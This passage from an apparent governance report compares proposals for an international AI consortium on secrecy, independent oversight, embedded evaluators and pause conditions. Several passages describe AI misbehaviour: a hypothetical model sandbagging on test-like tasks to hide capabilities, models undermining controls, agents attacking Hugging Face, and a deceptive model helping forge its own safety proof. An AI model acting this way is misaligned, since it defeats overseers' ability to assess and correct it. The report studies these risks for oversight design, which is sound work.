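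Publication would also help rivals. Brundage and MacAskill both want a joint project to build up a lead so that it can pause near a dangerous point. If the project published its training methods as it developed them, competitors with enough chips could keep level with it without stealing anything, and a pause of a few months would put them in front. Secrecy would give the project the months it needs for a pause, even if others will catch up anyway, as LAION would argue.

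### When a safety result is hazardous

One difficulty with publishing everything about safety while keeping everything about capability secret is that tools made for safety can also be used to cause harm. The attacks the NCSC described used hacking software that security experts originally designed for "red teaming", which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points.

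Hausenloy and colleagues raise a harder case in their proposal for MAGIC. One way to make AI safer is to find methods that get the same capability from smaller models, which would reduce reliance on large models that nobody understands. But anyone who learned such a method could use it to make the largest models much more capable.

Suppose a method achieves a given capability with a tenth of the usual computing power. MAGIC could use it to match GPT-4 with a smaller model that is easier to inspect. A company outside MAGIC could use the same method in a training run just below the legal limit of 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of what GPT-4 took, and get a model about as good, so the limit would no longer keep outsiders below GPT-4's level. A country that ignored the limit could apply the method to a run of 10^26 FLOP and get the equivalent of 10^27, if the gain held up at that size.

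Alignment researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way of getting AI systems to do what people want. A system that follows instructions more reliably is also a better product. OpenAI used the technique to turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose success intensified the race between companies.

This is why Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to vet all its research before sharing it. That is reasonable for methods like the one above, but it would be excessive for many other safety results. If researchers discover that a common training method teaches models to conceal mistakes, other developers urgently need the warning, and it gives them little help in building a stronger model. A deadline for reviewers would limit the delay in sharing such results, but the MAGIC proposal does not set one.

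### The rules side by side

| Proposal | What outsiders or members receive | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | Everyone receives all results | Nobody has to, since there are no exceptions |
| Schuhmann and colleagues | Everyone receives the models and the results of safety research | Democratic institutions regulate high-risk work, but nobody has a stated power to withhold results |
| CLAIRE | The public has broad access to research and technology | Not stated |
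| Centre for Future Generations | Information is open unless there is a clear security reason, and access to the largest models narrows in three stages | Management chooses a programme's security tier, and member governments approve major releases |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Other researchers receive only what has passed vetting, while members share the benefits | Not stated |
| Oxford blueprint | Members can share research findings with one another | The founding members, in their agreement |
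| Intelsat for AGI | The treaty allows members to release weights but has no rule for research findings | Two-thirds of the votes for weights |

How much secrecy a project needs depends on what developers outside it are doing. MAGIC's strict secrecy rule makes most sense if its worldwide ban works, because few people elsewhere would then be training models dangerous enough to need the withheld safety methods. If the members of the Oxford partnership kept a good safety method to themselves, they would withhold it from the American and Chinese companies with the most capable models.

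### Who classifies a result, and who can appeal?

MAGIC's proposal doesn't specify who would do the vetting or what test they would apply. LAION would identify harmful developments by "broad scientific consensus". This works for well-known dangers but not for a new discovery, because scientists can't reach a consensus about something they haven't seen.

The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint comes closest to a procedure for deciding which results to keep secret. Management assigns each programme to a security tier, but does so near the start of the programme's five to seven years, before it has produced many results. A programme that looked harmless then may produce a dangerous result in its fourth year. The blueprint provides for outside reviews at agreed milestones, which would be a natural time to reconsider the tier, but it does not give the reviewers that task. It also gives scientists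 no way to appeal management's choice.

An appeal is important because management has reasons to classify too much. Everyone can see who approved a published result that contributes to an attack, but probably nobody will find out if management withholds a result that would have prevented an accident elsewhere. Secrecy can also hide embarrassing results, such as a failed safety test just before member governments vote on the budget. The Centre's threat to end programmes that hide information without a clear security reason may deter programme directors, but the leaders who assign the tiers would also judge whether a reason was clear.

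Biologists have argued in public about whether to publish hazardous results. In December 2011 an American biosecurity advisory board recommended that two research groups leave the methods out of their papers on bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets. The groups revised the papers, the board reconsidered in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full that year. People still disagree about whether publishing them was wise, but the researchers knew who had objected and why, they could respond, and the board did not work for either laboratory. A consortium could reproduce these conditions by requiring written reasons for each classification, an expiry date after which the result becomes public unless someone renews the secrecy, and an appeal to reviewers with security clearance who do not answer to the director.

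### One discovery under each rule

Suppose researchers looking for signs of deception find a way to follow what a model is learning while it trains. They can see when it begins to mislead the people grading it and which training data teach it nothing new. By leaving those data out, they cut the computing power needed for a given result to a fifth.

Under CERN's rule, the consortium's researchers would have to publish the result in full. Safety researchers everywhere could then start checking other models for deception, but every developer would also gain a fivefold improvement in efficiency, about as much as a year's growth in training compute now provides. ITER's rule would let the consortium delay publication but not prevent it.

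LAION and CLAIRE would probably reach the same outcome. LAION might move further experiments into a secure laboratory once enough scientists agreed the method was harmful, but the results would still be public.

An interpretability project at the laboratory proposed by the Centre for Future Generations would probably start in the lower security tier, where the Centre's 2024 report places such research. If the project's method turned out to speed up training significantly, dozens of people might already know it, because partner universities would be taking part. Management could then claim a clear security reason for silence, but it would be asking academics to keep a secret they had not expected to have. The report recommends openness "where responsible" and security "where necessary", and in this case the two conditions conflict.

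MAGIC would almost certainly withhold the method, since this is very close to the case its proposal was meant to cover. Its own teams could use the method to build models that are easier to inspect, if the internal barriers between research groups let them learn of it. Developers working legally below the limit would lack a useful safety tool.

The members of the Oxford partnership could share the method among themselves and gain on their larger rivals. Each additional member would make a leak more likely. Meanwhile, the American and Chinese companies would be training more capable models without being able to detect the deception.

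Under MacAskill's treaty, handing the method to private companies would count as transferring intellectual property and need two-thirds of the votes. Publishing it for the whole world is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently do that alone with its 52 per cent. The contractor's engineers would already know the method, so the contract would have to prevent them from using it in their company's own models.

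None of the proposals describes how to divide such a discovery into parts to publish and parts to keep secret. The consortium might publish a version of the tool that inspects finished models, along with the finding that deception can appear during training, and withhold the technique for choosing data. Competent researchers could eventually work out the rest from what was published. Until then, safety researchers elsewhere could use the tool without other developers gaining the faster training method.

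## Safety divisions and independent overseers compared

If a consortium's managers decide what stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether the secrecy protects the public or the managers. Someone other than the managers has to be able to see the secret material. Safety research also needs staff and money that managers can't move to a more urgent project. The table compares what the proposals provide. "Silent" means the proposal does not address the point.

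| Proposal | Safety unit and protected budget | Overseer, and who appoints it | What it can see and publish | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | Silent on both | A "monitoring agency"; silent on who appoints it | Silent | Silent |
| A Narrow Path | Strong safety protocols promised for GUARD | A treaty commission, whose authority over GUARD is unclear | Strong monitoring promised | Unclear who accepts a proof of safety |
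| Brundage's merger | Neither | Mostly the project's own members, plus visiting scientists | Visitors study the best models but cannot take the weights | None for visitors |
| Belfield's partnership | Neither | A separate agency, probably with the same countries as members | The agency could inspect data centres and track models | Mainly a threat to cut off chips |
| Centre for Future Generations | No safety unit, but at least 25 per cent for foundational research | Two expert boards, which member governments appoint | Both boards audit, and one publishes part of its findings | The boards advise and member governments decide |
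| Intelsat for AGI | Neither | Governors from countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment | The governors have no scientific auditors | More than a third of the votes can block deployment but not training |
| Bengio's network | Safe and defensive AI is the laboratories' whole purpose | An umbrella organisation; silent on who chooses its leaders | It sets common safety standards | No stated power to halt training |
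| Oxford blueprint | Neither | Member governments | No independent safety review | None stated |

Only the Centre for Future Generations' plan protects any of the funding, and it is also the only one that combines overseers from outside the management with a promise to publish. The Centre's 2024 report also included a risk unit, RAID, which was the closest thing to a safety division, but the later blueprint dropped it.

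The MAGIC proposal does not mention a safety unit because, in a sense, every employee would work on safety. In *Taking control*, Miotti calls the consortium "the world's unified AGI safety project". But this arrangement gives nobody the separate job of telling the builders that they are wrong. The paper also promises "democratic oversight" without describing how it would work.

### A yardstick from a national project

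*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes that the United States government has taken over AGI development and examines how to make that less dangerous. It takes no position on whether the government should do so. The paper is a good benchmark for a consortium because a consortium would also be a single state-owned project.

The paper announces four priorities for the project's leaders but sets out only three. The first is to keep measuring how hard alignment is. For example, if methods for reducing deception stop working on larger models, that is evidence that alignment is hard. The second is to keep open the option of abandoning the race, and the third is to plan from the start for what happens after AGI. Seven safety features follow from these priorities.

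The first is a set of rules for reporting bad news to the leadership. Technical staff would report on a regular schedule, whenever a model showed one of a list of capabilities, and after each set increase in "effective compute", which accounts for better algorithms as well as more computation. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's framework required new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a doubling takes about five months and a sixfold increase about thirteen. Better algorithms would shorten both intervals.

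Urgent warnings would travel through a channel like CRITIC, an American intelligence system. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to a panel of three people outside their chain of command, as staff can at America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They could keep their names secret by having a representative speak for them.

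All of this could carry over to a consortium, but the treaty would have to provide the legal protection, since American whistleblower laws may not cover a Dutch engineer at an international laboratory. The treaty would also have to specify who receives urgent warnings, because telling every member that a model can now break into power grids would also reveal that there is such a model to steal.

The second feature is a pause protocol, which allows junior staff, as well as the American president, to halt a training run. A consortium could adopt most of it, but would have to decide who would hold the president's power.

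The third is a board of technical experts with legal power to refuse a larger training run or the use of a new model in the project's own research. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the appointment procedure from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees America's nuclear weapons plants. The president names up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates. A consortium would have no equivalent of the Senate, but it could limit membership by country rather than by party and ask several national academies for candidates.

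The fourth feature is a pair of teams. Auditors would check whether staff follow the safety rules and look for ways the rules could fail. A risk-monitoring team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe before each new stage of development. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the risk-monitoring team to have no part in deciding whether to proceed, because people who want to go ahead may skew their estimates. The estimates would be rough in any case, since there is no established method for making them. This arrangement would work equally well in a consortium, provided the treaty gave the auditors the right to demand documents, as American statute does for inspectors general.

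The fifth, a geopolitics division, would track rival projects and prepare for crises such as a military threat or a coup by people inside the project. It has to be separate from the builders, who could exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that false estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less careful. This feature is the hardest to transfer, because Belfield's allies could perhaps share intelligence on China, but China might be a member of MAGIC. Planning for an internal coup would matter more in a consortium, since any member might attempt one.

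By contrast, the sixth, a laboratory for verification technology, suits a consortium better than a national project. It would develop ways to check that countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI, such as chips that block prohibited computations. Rivals have cooperated on this kind of research before, as in 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested instruments for detecting underground nuclear explosions.

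The last feature is a plan for automated research, with board-approved limits on what AI systems may do as researchers and how much they may speed up the work. Hastings-Woodhouse reasons that if these systems made development 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it. This feature would apply unchanged to a consortium.

### How many features each proposal has

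No proposal meets any of the seven in full. A more generous count gives a point for any provision that does part of a feature's job:

- **Five:** Brundage has whistleblower protection, tests at milestones, members testing one another's models, intelligence on rivals, and supervised use of AI for safety research. The Centre for Future Generations has regular reports to its governing board, if-then rules, a board that approves scaling, expert audits, and possible work on chips for verification.
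- **Four:** *A Narrow Path* has a kill switch, monitoring, international verification and a ban on AI that improves AI, though Miotti does not make clear whether the ban would bind GUARD.
- **Three:** MAGIC has an incomplete stop rule, the monitoring agency and mutual verification. Belfield has safety cases, a supervising agency and chip-based controls. MacAskill has a scaling policy, a voting board and checks on large training runs outside the project.
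- **One:** Bengio's network has an umbrella body, and the Oxford blueprint has governments supervising the managers.

These scores favour long proposals such as Brundage's over short sketches such as the MAGIC paper. None of the seven features is a protected budget, which is an important omission. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal includes a safety and alignment team, with a separate group for each line of research, but reserves no money for it. The Centre's proposal goes further by setting a 25 per cent minimum.

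The biggest shortfall in the proposals by the Centre for Future Generations and MacAskill is in the board. Both give binding power to governments, and the Centre's experts can only advise. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the people with binding power to have the expertise themselves, so that a minister can't approve a safety case without understanding it.

### What two companies accepted in autumn 2026

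Companies have given outsiders more access than most of these plans would. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. Its six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that they can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive details.

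METR soon used this freedom. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic redacted METR's October assessment heavily, and more broadly than the announcement suggested, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

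OpenAI followed on 16 November with four groups, which it names in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research has six people there for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the work.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and sets its own priorities within the agreed access.
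- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's internal alignment tests.
- Goodfire studies the inside of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI's terms are stricter than Anthropic's. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings.

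Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

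No consortium proposal promises outsiders both the daily access that METR has at Anthropic and a right to publish. The Centre for Future Generations' proposal comes closest, since its Mission Alignment Board could publish findings without management interference. Brundage's visiting scientists would see the models but have no guaranteed right to report on how the project is run. The omission is understandable because most of the plans date from before 2026, when no leading company had accepted such terms either. It would be harder to excuse in a treaty negotiated now.

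The consortium plans could offer more in another respect, because a treaty can make oversight permanent. A month before Anthropic gave METR its desks, Gyges (2026) objected to Amodei's promise, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR also admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors. The public disagreement in November suggests that these ties have not silenced METR, but it still can't stop Anthropic from training a model.

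A consortium would have particular reason to copy the early access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught problems such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because those problems arose much earlier in development. MAGIC might also keep a model inside the laboratory for years. Transluce's restriction would then defeat the purpose of the access, because it would stop the overseers from writing about nearly every model they examined.

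The overseers would also need to publish the reasons for their verdicts. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor's signature is useful because accountants agree on how to check a balance sheet. Without similar agreement about AI, a certificate that a model is under control would mean little to scientists who could not examine the reasons for it.

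### Who oversees the states?

A government can fine a company that breaks a rule, demand its records or take it to court. In a consortium, the governments that would normally do this own the project, fund it and sit on its council. Anthropic says an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. By that standard, no member government could evaluate the consortium, because each is a part owner.

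If the safety staff want to stop a training run and the council sides with the director, they may have no one else to appeal to. If the consortium also has a monopoly, no other laboratory has a comparable model for checking its claims.

The American government has had a similar problem with its nuclear weapons plants, which belong to the Department of Energy. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee them. The department must give the board access and respond to its recommendations, but it may reject them. Even this limited check relies on Congress being separate from the department. But the governments on a consortium's council would also write its treaty, and they could amend it if the overseers became inconvenient.

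One remedy is a board of outside experts, as in the Brussels plan. The experts would understand the evidence better than ministers, but ministers can ignore advice. In 1945 the committee that advised the American president on nuclear energy consulted four physicists, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding. Qualified people would also be scarce. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. A consortium would be hiring many of those who had, and Gyges's complaint about social ties would apply to many of the qualified people left.

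A separate agency, such as Belfield's or the commission in *A Narrow Path*, would be good at catching managers who hid something from the member states. It would be much less useful if the member states had knowingly accepted a risk, since they would probably control the agency too.

Members could also check one another. In Brundage's proposal, companies would try to break each other's models; in Bengio's, laboratories could respond if one of them went wrong; and in MacAskill's, the founding countries would each hold part of the key to the weights. These checks work best against a power grab, because a country that suspects its partner has every reason to look closely. They work badly when all the members want the same thing, such as an early release. MacAskill's nine founders would collect most of the profit from one, but they have only about 9 per cent of the world's population, so most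 of the people it endangered would live elsewhere. A catastrophe would hurt the founders too, but they would still have reason to accept more risk than the rest of the world would choose.

That is an argument for giving some of the oversight to people from countries outside the project, who would share the danger but gain less from haste. None of the remedies gives such people the power to overrule the owners. Belfield's agency comes closest in principle, because it could admit countries with no stake in the partnership, but he expects it to leave out China, the outsider with the most expertise. However, an inspector from a rival country might pass on what they saw, or call for delay so that their country could catch up, as Brundage fears some members would. The consortium could reduce these risks by letting outside countries nominate experts but not give them orders, and by requiring several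 experts from different countries to agree before they could block a decision.

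## Conditions for pausing compared

Overseers with a veto still need a rule for when to use it. A pause condition has five parts: the finding or event that triggers the pause, who decides whether it has happened, what stops (training, deployment or both), how long the stop lasts, and what permits a restart. Leaving one out can make the others ineffective. If nobody is assigned to decide whether the trigger has occurred, staff can argue about it until the training run is over. Managers also have more reason to deny that anything triggered a pause if there is no restart rule, because they can't tell when the pause would end.

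In the table, "silent" again means the proposal does not address the point, and "Brussels design" means the laboratory planned by the Centre for Future Generations.

| Proposal | Trigger | Judge | What stops | How long | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Island | No proof that a system is safe | Silent | Sale outside the site, but not training | Until the proof exists | Proof of safety |
| MAGIC | Signs of dangerous capabilities, or no proof of safety | Silent | The training run, or all building | No limit | "New evidence and breakthroughs" |
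| A Narrow Path | For companies, a breach of the safety conditions or licence limits; for GUARD, results not "proven safe" | National regulators for companies; unclear for GUARD | Training or use at companies; only the release of results at GUARD | Silent | A company must remove or constrain the dangerous ability |
| Brundage's merger | Safety work falls behind an agreed limit | Silent | The project "could slow down" | As long as rivals allow | Silent |
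| Belfield's partnership | Tests have not shown a model to be safe and aligned | Silent for the partnership itself | Deployment | Until the tests succeed | Successful tests |
| Brussels design | None that requires a stop | Member governments approve larger runs and major releases | Whatever they refuse to approve | Silent | Silent |
| Intelsat for AGI | None yet, though the scaling policy could add one | Members, by vote | Deployment, unless two-thirds approve it; training, if a majority votes to stop | Silent | Another vote |
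| Bengio's network and the Oxford blueprint | None | Silent | Nothing | Silent | Silent |

No proposal for a joint project specifies all five. The Island and Belfield's partnership come closest, lacking only a judge, while MAGIC lacks both a judge and a usable test for restarting. Most of the plans have stronger protections for deployment than for training, because they withhold a model until somebody proves it safe or votes to release it. Only MAGIC requires the joint project itself to stop a training run. This is a serious gap in the other plans, because a laboratory can use a model in its own research long before releasing it.

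### A suspicious test, halfway through

Suppose that in the sixth week of a twelve-week training run, the safety team gives a saved copy of the model two versions of the same hacking exercise. The model fails the version that looks like a test and solves the one that looks like ordinary work. It may have learned to hide the ability from its evaluators, or the second version may have been easier because its wording contains a hint that nobody noticed. Finding out which explanation is right would take three weeks, and the staff disagree about whether to keep training in the meantime.

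MAGIC's rules favour stopping. Hausenloy and colleagues want overseers to be able to abort training on "signs" of dangerous capabilities, and an ambiguous test result is a sign even if it proves nothing. Their rules also require stopping when nobody has proved safety. But they do not specify whether the overseers, the director or the member states would issue the order, and a director who wanted to continue could deny that the test result was a sign.

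Under *A Narrow Path*, the answer depends on where the run takes place. At a licensed company, the national regulator could order a halt. The test doesn't show that the model has left its environment or improved another AI, so the regulator would probably have to rely on the rule against "unbounded" systems. That rule could apply because a developer that can't trust its own tests can't predict what its model will do. But it applies before deployment, so the company could ask to finish training first. At GUARD, the managers could stop the run, but it is unclear whether the Commission could make them.

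In the Brussels design, the Executive Director could stop the run the same day. If the director refused, the Scaling and Deployment Board could only recommend a halt, and with six weeks left the run might finish before member governments acted.

Under Intelsat for AGI, the contractor's engineers would see the result first and could stop on their own initiative. If they continued, the United States could order a halt. Because the draft treaty omits the kill switches, US allies could do so only if the members had already agreed on a scaling policy that required a stop.

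The Oxford blueprint has no rule for this case. Appointed managers would run the laboratory under the supervision of member governments, and Abecassis and colleagues want those managers to be free to act quickly. The managers could use that freedom to stop the run or to finish it, depending on how cautious or ambitious they are.

All five designs would therefore let somebody stop. Only MAGIC's would make stopping a duty, and nobody in particular would have that duty.

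Ambiguous evidence of this kind is common. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". By the autumn, METR thought that the models of 15 July might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two documents that Anthropic produced in November. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic put that model below the threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, it announced in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the filing relied on what Anthropic expected from future models. But a pause condition based on such thresholds could have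 taken effect in July, in November or not yet, depending on who judged and what counted as evidence.

### Borrowing a company's safety framework

The Brussels design and Intelsat for AGI both leave these details to a type of document that AI companies invented. The Brussels laboratory's framework would build on those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. MacAskill's treaty would include a "responsible scaling policy", which is Anthropic's name for its own framework. The version that the drafters used as a model could determine whether either project would ever have to stop.

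According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The policy's two revisions in 2025 adjusted several thresholds and narrowed one security standard, but kept the basic commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

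MacAskill's treaty, which Forethought published on 26 January 2026, uses the term "responsible scaling policy". When he wrote it, the best-known such policy, Anthropic's, included a promise to stop training. Anthropic removed that promise when it rewrote the policy on 24 February. Semafor reported the change and said that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

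Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay development in only two situations:

- **It has a clear lead.** Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. It then delays until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
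- **Its competitors are all careful.** Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk. Anthropic then delays until its own precautions are at least as good.

A model counts as "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if more computing power and better algorithms would normally give a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled pace would give an 81-fold gain.

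In other circumstances Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause, and since April the policy has made explicit that the company may choose one. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on risks other developers create anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. Anthropic plans a further policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

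The duty that comes with a clear lead will rarely bind Anthropic, because its closest rivals are usually a few months behind or ahead. A consortium with a monopoly would always have a clear lead, so if MAGIC copied the current text, it would have to delay every highly capable model until it had a strong argument for safety. The same text would be a weaker rule for a laboratory that trailed the American companies, as the Brussels and Oxford ones would at first. Such a laboratory would have to delay only if all its competitors had contained their risks and it had not.

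The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework comes closer to an unconditional stop. When a model reaches "critical" capability, the highest level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development and not just before release. It also commits to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards. But OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework, revised in September 2025, relies mainly on safety cases, which a governance body must accept before Google releases a model that has reached a critical level. The revision extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

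An accident, not one of these levels, led OpenAI to stop training in the summer of 2026. Sam Altman said that its agents' attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The pause lasted two weeks (Kahn, 2026).

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no accident had forced it to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei gives the main purposes as protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models.

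The delay has all five parts of a pause condition, but Anthropic controls each of them. The trigger was Anthropic's own decision that the next generation needed better security and alignment than the company could then provide. Training can restart when the company is satisfied with its progress. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

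One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that somebody would blow the whistle. Neither could settle the question from the announcement. METR's team in Anthropic's offices might be able to settle it, which is a good reason for any project that promises to pause to have such a team.

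Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6 per cent of the delay, although the group thinks its model's figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can still test ideas on smaller models and use existing ones to write code, so they should have better methods when pretraining begins in January than they had in November.

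Anthropic also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland expects that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days.

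The waiting period has a larger effect than the pretraining delay because it applies to every new model rather than only once. It also slows the loop in which AI systems help to build their successors. But Gould and Bostock still find the effect modest, since researchers can keep using the best existing model, which is only slightly worse. For a consortium, what a pause stops therefore matters at least as much as how long it lasts. A treaty that halted only large training runs could delay AI development very little, even if the official pause was long.

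All these figures come from one forecasting model, and they measure how much later dangerous AI would arrive, not how much safer it would be. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to set up security for the new model's weights before they exist, the delay could be worth much more than three days.

### Pausing alone and pausing with a monopoly

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A single company can pause only for as long as it is willing to lose ground. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic had earlier suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing development.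 According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company said the mechanism would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone, and asks the American government to support international work on tools for slowing down together. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

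A project with a monopoly could stop training, experiments and the use of AI in research all at once without being overtaken by a competitor. But the monopoly has to include every country that could otherwise catch up. An American project with eight allies would still have China as a competitor, perhaps less than a year behind on Amodei's figures. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. MAGIC, which would be open to China, could in principle wait that long. Belfield's partnership could not, and Intelsat for AGI could only if China joined or accepted its limit on outside training.

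Even a worldwide monopoly would need its pause to cover research as well as model building. MAGIC would "stop building" if it could not prove its models safe, but its researchers would presumably keep looking for breakthroughs, some of which would make the next model more capable. If they also used AI in this research, the jump in capability after the pause could be much larger than the project had planned for.

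### Which way to err

MAGIC's default is to stop work until somebody shows that it is safe. The Brussels design, and Intelsat for AGI in the case of training, let work continue until somebody shows enough danger to persuade those in charge. Both defaults lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear, but they differ in cases like the suspicious test, where nobody can show either safety or danger.

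Suppose that finishing the training of a deceptive model would do 50 times as much harm as stopping the training of one that isn't deceptive. (The figure is invented, and for a catastrophe it would be far too low.) Stopping is then better whenever the chance of deception is above one in 51, or about 2 per cent. A council that waited until deception was more likely than not would continue training even if the chance were 40 per cent. A three-week pause also wastes fairly little, because developers save copies of a model throughout training and can resume from the latest one, and the chips can do other work in the meantime.

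Waiting for proof of danger also works less well the better a model is at deceiving its testers, because they will find less evidence. Stopping until there is proof of safety doesn't fully solve this problem, because a deceptive model could help produce the proof. Anthropic's policy recommends that once AI systems do much of the work behind risk assessments, analysts consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

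The drawback of MAGIC's default is that a stop may never end, and the pressure to accept a looser reading of "proof" would grow the longer it lasted. Lifland expects disputes over any decision to block a model, given the state of the science, but would still give governments that power because companies can't weigh the risks of their own work impartially. Governments in a consortium would have the same difficulty, since they would also be judging their own work.

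A treaty could combine the defaults by making the first stop automatic and short. For example, any two outside experts could pause a training run for three weeks by stating a concern in writing. The pause would cover the run and any use of the model in the laboratory's own research. After three weeks, the run would stay paused unless a majority of the experts voted to resume it. A false alarm would delay training by three weeks, and a director who wanted to continue would have to persuade the experts, who would not have to prove that the model was dangerous.

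## The objection that governance stands in for a technical alignment plan

A pause gives researchers time to examine a suspicious model, but it doesn't tell them how to repair one. Some critics make the same complaint about a consortium as a whole. Their argument has three steps:

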